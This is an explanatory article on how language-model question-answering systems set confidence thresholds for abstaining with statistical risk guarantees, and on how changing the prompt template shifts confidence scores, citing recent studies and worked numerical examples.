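# Prompt-template changes and confidence-based abstention in language models: threshold transfer and recalibration

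## What is confidence-based abstention, and how is its threshold set?

Confidence-based abstention is a rule under which a question-answering system gives each answer a confidence score, returns the answer if the score is high enough, and otherwise declines to answer. The operator of a medical information page, for example, may well prefer a language model that refers a third of the questions to a nurse over one that answers everything and gets one answer in five wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best way to trade errors against refusals when each has a known penalty, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 recast it as a trade-off between the share of questions a system answers and how often its answers are wrong.

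In practice, operators rarely know how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to judge how much worse a wrong decision is than a needless handover. Its method lets the operator set a tolerable error rate instead, as do current methods for language models.

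### Template, score and threshold

The software around a language model wraps every question in a prompt template, which consists of the fixed instructions, worked examples, answer markers and chat formatting that stay the same while the question changes. A template can be just the words "Question:" and "Answer:" on either side of the text, or a paragraph asking the model to act as a science teacher and reply with one letter. The system takes an answer and a confidence score from the model's output, and the score is higher when the model is more confident. The system gives the answer if the score is at or above a threshold set by the operator, and otherwise abstains. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes this use of a threshold as a frequent use of uncertainty estimates in deployed systems.

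For multiple-choice questions there is a cheap and natural score. The model assigns a probability to each option letter as its next output. The system divides those probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one over the options, and takes the highest. Suppose the letters A to D get 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, while the remaining 0.60 goes to words that are not options at all. After division by 0.40 the four letters stand at 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. The answer is A and the confidence score is 0.75. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use the negative logarithm of the same quantity:

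s(x) = −log max_k p′_k, where p′_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_k is the model's raw score (its logit) for option k. Lower values on this scale mean higher confidence, and a confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.288. Because the negative logarithm only reverses the order of the answers, a threshold of 0.288 on this scale accepts exactly the same answers as a threshold of 0.75 on the original one.

None of this requires a score of 0.75 to mean a 75% chance of being right, because labelled examples determine what the threshold means. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that answers more likely to be wrong get lower scores. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which elicits confidence from the model that gives the answer, describes its thresholds as "empirical operating points, not literal probabilities".

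Two quantities describe how a system behaves at a threshold t. Write C for the confidence score of a randomly drawn question.

participation(t) = P(C ≥ t)

risk(t) = P(answer wrong | C ≥ t)

Participation is the share of questions the system answers. Most papers call this coverage, but in conformal prediction (a family of methods that return sets of candidate answers), coverage means how often the set contains the right answer. Risk is the error rate among only the questions the system answers, so a system that abstains on almost every question can have a very low risk and be nearly useless.

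Plotting risk against participation for every possible threshold gives the risk–participation curve, which depends on the score as well as the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. One was the highest output probability, and the other measured how much the output varied when they ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% participation, about 10% of the answers were wrong with the highest-probability score and more than 20% with the variation score.

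### Calibration, step by step

The operator fixes two numbers in advance. The risk budget, α, is the highest risk the operator accepts. The failure probability, δ, is the accepted chance that an unlucky draw of labelled examples yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds α. Salem and colleagues, who change the prompt in one of their eight experiments, use α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

The operator also needs a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that is kept separate from the questions later used to test the system. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold in three stages. In the first, the operator runs every calibration question through the model and records the confidence score and whether the answer was right. For a candidate threshold, these records give n, the number of questions the system would have answered, and k, the number of those it got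 wrong.

The observed error rate k/n comes from a limited sample and may flatter the system. The second stage therefore replaces it with an upper bound, usually one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The bound U is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, k errors or fewer among n answers, would have a probability of only δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) · U^j · (1 − U)^{n−j} = δ

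The same number is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which statistical software can compute. The third stage keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound does not exceed the budget α.

The binomial formula is valid even though n, the number of answered questions, is random. Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* by classifying each calibration question as withheld, answered correctly, or answered wrongly. If the questions are independent draws, the number of wrong answers among the n answered questions follows a binomial distribution whose error rate is the risk at that threshold.

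An invented example shows the procedure at work. Take 400 calibration questions, four candidate thresholds, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | Answered (n) | Participation | Wrong (k) | Observed risk | Upper bound | Within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 13.9% | no |
| 0.95 | 100 | 25% | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% | yes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 50% | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% | yes |
| 0.60 | 300 | 75% | 27 | 9.0% | 12.2% | no |

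The rule picks a threshold of 0.85. An operator who trusted the observed error rates would have picked 0.60, where the 9% error rate looks safe but the data are still compatible with a true risk of 12%. The 0.99 threshold fails even though the system made no mistakes there, because 20 answers are too few to show that its risk is below 10%.

How many would be enough? With k = 0 the sum has a single term and the equation shrinks to (1 − U)^n = δ. For the bound to come in at or under 0.10, the probability of n correct answers in a row from a system that errs 10% of the time must be at most 0.05:

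0.9^n ≤ 0.05

Since 0.9^28 is 0.052 and 0.9^29 is 0.047, a threshold can pass only if the model answers at least 29 examples, and with exactly 29, every answer must be correct. A system that abstains half the time therefore needs about 58 labelled examples.

The choice of bound matters at these sizes. Some papers use a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. With no errors, it needs 150 answers to reach 0.10. Dong and Shinnou tried both bounds on seven models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with a budget of 0.10, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 77% of the questions under the Clopper–Pearson bound and 72% under Hoeffding's. For Vicuna-7B, which gets 41% of the questions wrong if it answers all of them, no threshold passed in 66 of 100 random splits under Clopper–Pearson and in all 100 under Hoeffding's.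 Finding no passing threshold is a legitimate outcome, in which the system abstains on every question because the labelled data cannot support the budget.

### Why the search over thresholds needs care

Raising the threshold can increase the risk, meaning the error rate among the answers given. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and right, then lowering the threshold to admit them one at a time gives error rates of 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Admitting the third and fourth answers therefore lowers the risk. This happens whenever the newly admitted answers have a lower error rate than those already admitted.

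With more data the zigzags smooth out, but they vanish only if the score ranks answers well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the threshold can never raise the risk if less confident answers always have an expected error at least as high as more confident ones. Models can break that condition by being confidently wrong about a whole class of questions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case. The most confident tenth of the answers are all right, the next tenth all wrong, the next four tenths all right and the last four tenths all wrong. As an operator loosens the threshold and participation rises, the true risk stays within a 20% budget up to 12.5% participation, exceeds it from there to 50%, is within it again up to 62.5%, and exceeds it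 beyond that.

A second difficulty would remain even if risk were perfectly well behaved. Each bound in the table above holds with probability 95% when the operator looks at that threshold alone. A search looks at many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, so every threshold whose true risk is over budget is another opportunity for one to pass by chance. Neighbouring thresholds let through mostly the same answers, so their results are correlated and the probabilities do not simply add up. Still, the overall probability of choosing a threshold that is over budget can exceed δ.

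*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a standard multiple hypothesis testing problem. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds α, and the operator may use the threshold only after rejecting that hypothesis. For abstention, the test again uses the binomial probability of k or fewer errors among n answers if the true risk is α. This probability is at most δ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the risk is at most α. Because this involves many tests, the procedure must also keep the probability of any false rejection across the whole set of thresholds at or below δ.

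The crudest way to correct for testing several thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. In the invented example, each of the four thresholds must pass at 0.0125. If the true risk is 10%, the probability of three or fewer errors in 100 answers is 0.008, so the threshold 0.95 passes, but the probability of twelve or fewer in 200 is 0.032, so 0.85 fails. The correction therefore lowers participation from 50% to 25%. With 100 candidates, a threshold with no observed errors needs 73 answers to pass, up from 29 without the correction.

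Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of that penalty. Before looking at the calibration data, the operator fixes an order for the thresholds, usually from strict to permissive, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance and does not require monotone risk. A poor order or a bump in the risk curve only makes the procedure stop early, so the model answers less often than it could have. If the operator in the example had decided beforehand to start at 0.95, then 0.95 and 0.85 would pass, 0.60 would fail, and the procedure would return 0.85, the same threshold as the uncorrected search but with a valid guarantee.

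The choice of starting threshold matters because a sequence that began at 0.99 would have too few accepted answers to pass its first test, and would certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop thresholds that accept fewer than 25 calibration examples. That minimum was enough in their image-classification experiment, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, where a threshold can pass with 15 accepted answers if all are correct. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the minimum would have to be at least 29. They also describe a version with several starting points, which divides δ by the number of starts. *I-CALM* (2026) adapts this version to language models because the Bonferroni correction is too conservative when many thresholds accept largely the same answers.

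### Three guarantees under similar names

Papers on abstention cite three families of method almost interchangeably. They do not promise the same thing.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts the calibration examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the loosest threshold that passes the exact binomial bound. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true risk at the chosen threshold is within the target. The search takes about log₂ m steps for m examples, or roughly 13 for 5,000, and each step uses δ divided by the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, the algorithm found a threshold with 79% participation and an error rate of 0.92% on fresh images.

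Learn then Test gives the same kind of guarantee, with a specified probability over the random draw of calibration data, but it is more general. It can control any error measure that has a valid test, control several measures at once, and handle more than one adjustable parameter.

Conformal risk control is different. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected value of a loss that can only shrink as the setting λ becomes more cautious. With losses between 0 and B and average calibration loss R̂(λ), the method takes the least cautious λ for which

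n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The guarantee is that the loss on the next case is at most α on average. The formula has no δ and no Clopper–Pearson bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes explicit that the average is over the calibration data as well as the test case. A particular calibration set can therefore give a setting whose true loss exceeds α without violating the guarantee. In the paper's tumour-detection experiment, with α = 0.10, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average is below α, but a large minority of the individual splits must have exceeded it. An operator who calibrates once and then deploys may care more about the loss from that single calibration than about the average.

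The requirement that the loss shrink as the system becomes more cautious is the bigger obstacle for abstention, because risk among answered questions does not satisfy it. The same 2022 paper proves that for losses without this property, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly does satisfy the requirement, because raising the threshold can only remove errors. But a system that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of 10% over all questions and a risk of 50% among those it answers, so limiting the first rate can leave the operator with a much higher risk than intended.

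Two papers from 2026 try to extend the expected-value approach to risk among answered questions. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, uses a loss that falls by α when the system accepts a correct answer and rises by 1 − α when it accepts a wrong one. The risk is within budget exactly when the expected change is zero or negative. His guarantee includes a penalty for instability, which grows with the number of places the chosen threshold moves in the ranking when one example is removed from the data. Wang, Ye and colleagues add that slack in the expected loss must be divided by participation to get the slack in the risk, so a slack of 0.01 at 20% participation means five percentage points of extra risk.

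They also calculate exactly what can go wrong without such a penalty. Using calibration sets of 25 examples from the population with four bands of right and wrong answers, they tested a published rule that scans every observed score and keeps the loosest threshold whose summed loss is at most −1. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the rule's risk is 20.8%, above the limit of 20%. This refutes the claim that the rule is safe for every distribution, but it gives little evidence about how often the rule exceeds its limit on real question sets, because the excess is small and the population was built to produce it. On real benchmarks, their corrected method usually answered fewer questions than the older Learn then Test, which had higher participation in 51 of 60 comparisons, though the two methods used their labels differently.

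The names of these methods are no longer used consistently. Salem and colleagues call their baseline "conformal risk control" and credit it to Angelopoulos and colleagues, but they describe a Clopper–Pearson bound with a δ, which belongs with selection with guaranteed risk and Learn then Test.

### Current practice: COIN and CIC

COIN is a fair example of how researchers now set thresholds for language models. It accepts a threshold only if the upper bound on the error rate is within the allowed limit at that threshold and at every stricter one. This amounts to testing thresholds from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure. Wang, Duan and colleagues justify the rule by saying that risk is typically monotone, but the fixed order of testing is a stronger justification because it works even when risk is not monotone. Applied literally, the rule could never accept a threshold,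 because one strict enough to admit only a single answer has an upper bound of 95% even if that answer is right. A working version therefore has to start at a threshold where the system already answers a reasonable number of questions.

The COIN paper tests its method on CommonsenseQA and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, using five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and δ = 0.05. Average test error across 100 random splits stayed within the budget. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gets about 16.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong if it answers them all. With a budget of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, counting any split that exceeded the budget as zero. An earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole calibration set kept 36 percentage points fewer. Reducing the calibration share from half of the data to a tenth made the system more cautious,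 as expected with a valid bound, and the error rate among answers fell from 14.2% to 13.1%.

The search for a threshold can easily go wrong, as it does in CIC, the method of Dong and Shinnou. Their theorem is sound and fixes K thresholds in advance, testing each at δ/K. But their printed algorithm tests every observed calibration score at the full δ, updates the choice each time a bound passes, and continues after failures. They call this fixed-sequence testing and appeal to near-monotone risk, but without stopping at the first failure it is an uncorrected search, which the theorem does not cover. The practical effect may be small. On CommonsenseQA with a budget of 0.10, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged a 9.2% error rate among its answers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points across splits. With that spread, a fair number of splits could have exceeded 10%, but the results tables do not report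 how many did.

Salem and colleagues counted how often a calibrated threshold exceeded its 10% error budget. They searched 100 thresholds using half of the 1,172 questions in ARC Challenge, a school science test, and tested the result on the other half. They repeated this on 500 random splits without changing the prompt or question type. The average error rate was between 5.4% and 7.0% for their three models, but the error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 11.0% of the splits for Qwen3-4B, 9.4% for Gemma-3-4B and 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with a nominal 5%.

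The small calibration set, which they blame because it makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose, does not explain the violations. The bound holds at every sample size, and a loose bound makes violations rarer. Other features of the setup are more plausible causes. The rule searches 100 thresholds without a correction for multiple testing or a stopping rule. They also count a violation whenever the error rate on several hundred test questions exceeds 10%, which can happen by chance even when the true risk is within budget. And both halves of the data come from the same pool, so a calibration half that happens to contain few errors leaves more for the test half. The experiment does not separate these causes. Anyone who uses this procedure to measure the effect of a new template has to compare the result with the violation rate of about 10% found without a template change, not with the 5% limit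 set by δ.

### What the guarantee covers

All of these methods assume at least that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Conformal risk control needs only this. The binomial bound also needs the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, which COIN and Learn then Test assume explicitly. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem under exchangeability, but their proof treats the cases as independent. Cases can be exchangeable without being independent. Questions from a single randomly chosen exam paper are an example, because an unusually hard paper makes all of them hard together.

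Each case in the threshold calculation is a pair of numbers, the confidence score and whether the answer was right, and doesn't include the text of the question. The template helps to produce both numbers. Dong and Shinnou therefore require that the deployed model and its way of generating answers stay fixed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) likewise holds the prediction model fixed for conformal risk control. The template is as much a part of this fixed setup as the model's weights. In the COIN experiments, for example, the multiple-choice prompt is meant to elicit a single option letter, and the system scores the response, so a different prompt would have given a different set of scores.

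So if an operator changes only the wording around the questions, the pairs of scores and errors may no longer be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, even though the model is the same and the questions are still exchangeable. The guarantee covers only the template used for calibration. The old threshold might still keep the risk within budget under the new wording, but the operator would have to measure the risk to find out.

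## How does a change of template alter a model's confidence?

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes the probability of each token from all the text before it. That text includes the question, but also the instructions, the worked examples, the answer marker, the hidden symbols that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and whatever the model has written so far. For an answer with tokens a₁ to a_n that follows a text c, the probability is a product:

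P(a₁ … a_n | c) = P(a₁ | c) · P(a₂ | c, a₁) · … · P(a_n | c, a₁ … a_{n−1})

Every factor depends on c. A new template changes c, so it can change the confidence score even if the question, the answer and the model stay the same.

When asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with no further instruction, a chat model may well begin its reply with "The capital" or "It's". This leaves little probability for "Canberra" as the first word, even if the model reliably answers correctly. A template with an instruction to give only the answer raises the probability of "Canberra" by making most of these other openings unlikely.

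The multiple-choice score from the previous section is partly protected against this effect. In the example there, the four letters had a total probability of 0.40 and A had 0.30, so the confidence was 0.75. If a new instruction multiplies all four probabilities by 2.4, their total rises to 0.96, but the confidence is still 0.75.

The protection fails when a template favours one letter over the others. Suppose a new template triples the weight of B, which is the same as adding log 3, or about 1.1, to its logit. The weights for that question become 0.30, 0.18, 0.03 and 0.01, and the confidence in A falls from 0.75 to 0.58. On another question, with original weights of 0.10, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the answer is still B, and its confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.88. The model gives the same two answers as before, but its confidence is now higher on the second question than on the first. On a question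 where A had only slightly more weight than B, the answer would change from A to B.

A template change can therefore affect the scores in two ways. A level shift raises or lowers them without changing the answers or their order by confidence. A ranking change alters that order, so the scores separate right answers from wrong ones better or worse than before.

Researchers first noticed the problem when accuracy changed with the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that the prompt's format and the choice and order of its worked examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. They traced these changes to a bias towards particular answers, such as those near the end of the prompt or common in the training data, and proposed contextual calibration to correct it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) changed only formatting,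 such as spacing and separators, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B. Accuracy alone does not show how a model's confidence changes when its answer stays the same, which work from 2026 measures directly.

### Measuring level and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The usual version sorts the answers into ten equal-width bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

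ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

A model can be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and still have an AUROC no better than chance. If a model gives 100 answers, gets 60 right and attaches a confidence of 0.9 to all of them, its ECE is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.5. A template that lowers every score to 0.6 brings the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.5, so a threshold still cannot separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

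AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a level shift cannot change it. If AUROC changes for a fixed set of answers, the order must have changed. The order can also change without affecting AUROC, because swaps that raise AUROC can cancel out swaps that lower it.

### The same answers after different text

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) is the cleanest test of the mechanism. Kim and Kang tested five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (two Mistral, two Qwen and one Llama) on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and part of MMLU (exam subjects). Each of the 20 combinations had between 734 and 1,155 questions. Each model answered every question once, in free text. Kim and Kang then kept the answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and recomputed the answer's probability after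 different preceding texts. Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which avoids penalising long answers.

In the bare context, the user's message is just the question followed by "Answer:". In the confidence prompt, which produced the answers, the message instructs the model to give only a short best guess and the probability that it is correct, and the model's reply starts with "Guess:". Moving the same answers from the bare context to the confidence prompt raised their mean confidence from 0.149 to 0.732. It also changed how the answers ranked by confidence, with mean AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757 and AUROC increasing in all 20 combinations.

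The average ECE barely changed, at 0.309 in the bare context and 0.308 under the confidence prompt, but only because accuracy happened to lie between the mean scores in the two conditions. The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 under the confidence prompt. An operator who checked only the average ECE would have missed this shift from underconfidence to overconfidence.

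The most informative measure for abstention is the average height of the risk–participation curve, which is the error rate among the k most confident answers, averaged over every k from one to the total number of answers. It fell from 0.496 to 0.392. The answers are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how they are ranked by confidence.

Part of the rise in level comes from how the answers were chosen. The models produced each answer under the confidence prompt by always taking the most probable next token, so the answer was bound to score well there. To check this, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers under a short instruction to give only a guess. The two sets had almost the same mean score in the bare context, but under the confidence prompt the answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher. The second set's mean also rose, from 0.157 to 0.545, although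 about four in ten of its answers were identical to the originals. Its AUROC rose from 0.573 in the bare context to 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.775 under the instruction that had produced it, so scoring answers under the prompt that produced them does not fully explain the better ranking.

This check also reflects a template change more realistically, because a deployed system normally generates and scores its answers under the same template. When each instruction is used for both steps, the confidence scores rank answers about equally well under the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.775, but the difference between having an instruction and having none is large.

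### The instruction matters more than the marker

The bare context and the confidence prompt differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang tried to separate the effects of those differences. They paired each of four user messages with each of two markers at the start of the model's reply, and scored the original answers in all eight versions.

| User message | Mean confidence, "Answer:" | Mean confidence, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
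|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the probability request | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The jump between the first row and the second comes from telling the model to give only a short guess, which adds more than 0.35 to the mean score and between 0.11 and 0.17 to the AUROC. With the "Guess:" marker, the AUROC gain varied by model, from 0.060 for Mistral-7B to 0.225 for Qwen2.5-7B.

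The marker matters much less. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed the mean score from 0.149 to 0.185 and the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.549. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised the AUROC by 0.062 after a plain question but barely changed it when the prompt included the short instruction.

When the template uses "Guess:", asking for a probability raises the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 and leaves the AUROC almost unchanged. When the template uses "Answer:", the same request leaves the mean score unchanged and lowers the AUROC by 0.033. These edits interact, so the effect of a phrase measured in one template cannot be assumed to hold in another.

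The main result held in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, where AUROC was again higher under the confidence prompt on every dataset. Three other ways of estimating calibration error changed the comparison by 0.027 or less on average, so the shifts in ECE don't depend on the use of ten bins. Results were less consistent for base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. That comparison is weak, because base models failed to use the requested format so often that fewer than 40% of the questions could be kept for three of the five.

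### Multiple-choice questions

When Kim and Kang showed the models the four answer options for each SciQ and MMLU question and had them reply with a letter, most of the effect of changing the template disappeared. AUROC changed by an average of 0.043 across models and datasets. More than two-thirds of the total change came from Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC moved by 0.173 on SciQ and 0.122 on MMLU. The average change for the other four models was about 0.016. Calibration also shifted most for Qwen3.5-9B, by 0.343 and 0.148, compared with at most 0.057 for the other four.

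These results do not show that letter answers are immune to template changes. Both multiple-choice prompts included an instruction to give only the letter, so the experiment never tested the edit that had mattered most with free text. The fairer comparison is with the change from the short instruction to the full confidence prompt in free text, which also shifted AUROC only slightly, by 0.050 on average. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, and an operator who had tested the two prompts only on the other four models could not have predicted it. The paper does not explain why this model differs.

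### A calibration map from one context fails in another

A common way to correct confidence scores is to fit a curve that turns each raw score into an estimated chance of being right. In an appendix to their paper, Kim and Kang test whether such a curve still works when the context changes. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best curve that never decreases, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. They judged the results by the Brier score (lower is better), which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

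With isotonic curves fitted and tested in the same context, the Brier score was 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 under the confidence prompt. The curve can correct any shift in the overall level of confidence, so the remaining difference reflects better ranking under the confidence prompt.

Moving the curves between prompts raised the Brier score much more. Applying the curve from the confidence prompt to scores from the bare context added 0.124, and the opposite move added 0.149. The resulting Brier scores, about 0.32 in both directions, are worse than the 0.25 that a system would get by reporting 50% for every answer. Platt scaling added 0.128 in the first direction but only 0.049 in the other. The Brier score rose in all 20 combinations, for both methods, in both directions and in every repeat. The answers were identical throughout, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Kim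 and Kang conclude that operators should also set an abstention threshold in the context where they will use it.

### Mild rewordings move the scores less

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a much smaller effect. They wrote ten versions of a request for a brief answer, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation", and tested them on eleven models, from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters plus GPT-4o. The test used 1,000 questions from each of four open-ended question sets. They compared ten confidence methods, including the probability of the answer's tokens, confidence that the model states in words, and small classifiers that use the model's internal activations.

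Their robustness score looks at one question at a time. It takes the prompts that led to an answer with the same meaning as the default prompt's answer, computes the standard deviation of the confidence across them, averages over questions, and subtracts the result from one:

robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence across the prompts kept)

Most methods scored between 0.89 and 0.99, and the lowest average was 0.86, for one of the classifiers on TriviaQA. Token probability, which Xia and colleagues compute in essentially the same way as Kim and Kang, scored 0.94 or 0.95 on every dataset. The token probability of an unchanged answer therefore typically varied by five or six percentage points across the ten wordings.

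These scores look more reassuring than they are. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5, not 0. A method can also score 0.95 if its confidence varies by five points on every question, or if it stays constant on nine questions out of ten and swings between 0 and 1 on the tenth. Such swings occur with one method that has the model judge whether its own proposed answer is true and takes the probability of "True" as its confidence. For a science question that Qwen-14B answered correctly with "anode" under all ten wordings, this probability was 1.00 under five wordings and 0.00 under the other five.

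The filter on answers also makes the methods look better than they are, because the score excludes every prompt that changed the meaning of the answer. Only 64% of the prompts remained on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. Confidence probably moves most on questions whose answers change easily with the prompt, and those questions contribute least to the score.

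A method also gets a higher robustness score if it squeezes its outputs into a narrow range, and one that gave every answer the same confidence would score a perfect 1. Xia and colleagues asked Mistral-123B which element has the symbol Ti, and the token probability of the answer ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across the ten prompts, for a robustness of 0.93. Platt scaling compressed the same scores into a range from 0.68 to 0.73 and raised the robustness to 0.99. The compression didn't make abstention more consistent, because a threshold of 0.88 on the original scale and the matching threshold on the compressed scale withhold the answer under the same three prompts.

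Finally, the score does not account for where a threshold lies. A five-point change in confidence is harmless if few answers have confidence near the threshold, but it can change many decisions if most of them do. The score also does not distinguish a template that lowers all confidence values together from one that changes their order. The experiment shows that paraphrasing a short instruction usually moves confidence by a few points, but not that a threshold would keep the same risk under the new wording.

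### Rewording the request for confidence

When a model is asked to state its confidence in words or numbers, the wording of that request matters more than the wording of the question prompt. Xia and colleagues asked for the confidence in a second message, after the model had answered. Average robustness was 0.986 when they varied only the first message and 0.913 when they varied only the second, which correspond to typical spreads of 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points.

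The difference makes sense, because most rewordings of the first message left the answer unchanged, so the model then received almost the same request for confidence. The seven versions of that request differed more. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10), some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two had the model choose a phrase such as "Highly Likely" from a list. Scores agreed more closely across changes of scale or keyword than between numbers and phrases. The researchers converted each phrase to a fixed number, such as 0.9 for "Highly Likely" and 0.7 for "Likely", which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

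Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang placed ready-made answers after "Guess:" and had the model supply only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, it gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. A template that changes how the model spells or abbreviates its answers can therefore change its stated confidence about as much as replacing a wrong answer with a correct one.

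### Examples and reasoning change the answers too

The template changes in these experiments mostly left the answer unchanged. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) studied larger changes in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They asked 12 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs of variables from six published causal diagrams. Their five prompts gave the variable names alone, added definitions, added a request for step-by-step reasoning, added five worked examples, or combined the examples with reasoning. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

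Reasoning prompts improved the calibration of stated confidence for some models without reliably improving the ranking. For Qwen2.5-72B on a diagram about COVID vaccines, adding reasoning to the definitions-only prompt lowered the calibration error from 0.012 to 0.004 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.664. The study squares the gap in each bin, so its calibration errors are not comparable with those of Kim and Kang. No prompt was best across all models and datasets.

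Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. In the prompts without examples or reasoning, the model is asked for its confidence "that A directly causes B". A reply of "No, 5%" may mean a 5% chance of a causal link, but the scoring counts it as 5% confidence in "No". Nearly all the pairs have no direct link, so this misreading would give many correct answers low confidence scores. It would explain why Gemma-4-E4B, given only definitions, had an AUROC of 0.104 on the largest diagram, far worse than random. The reasoning template labels the field just "Confidence", and with it the model's calibration error fell from 0.499 to 0.040 and its AUROC rose to 0.382. That template also puts the answer and confidence fields before the reasoning field, so a model that follows the layout gives both before it reasons.

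The confidence computed from the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" failed more completely. The smallest diagram has 42 ordered pairs, 8 of them true links. For Qwen2.5-72B under the reasoning prompt, the Brier score was 0.810, or 34/42, which is the score for answering yes to every pair with full confidence. Yet the model's written replies under the same prompt were yes for only 14 pairs. With definitions alone, the logit score was 0.048, which corresponds to two confident mistakes. A likely cause is that the reasoning template ends with the word "Reasoning:". If Kumar and colleagues read the logits right after that word, the model was about to write an explanation, not an answer.

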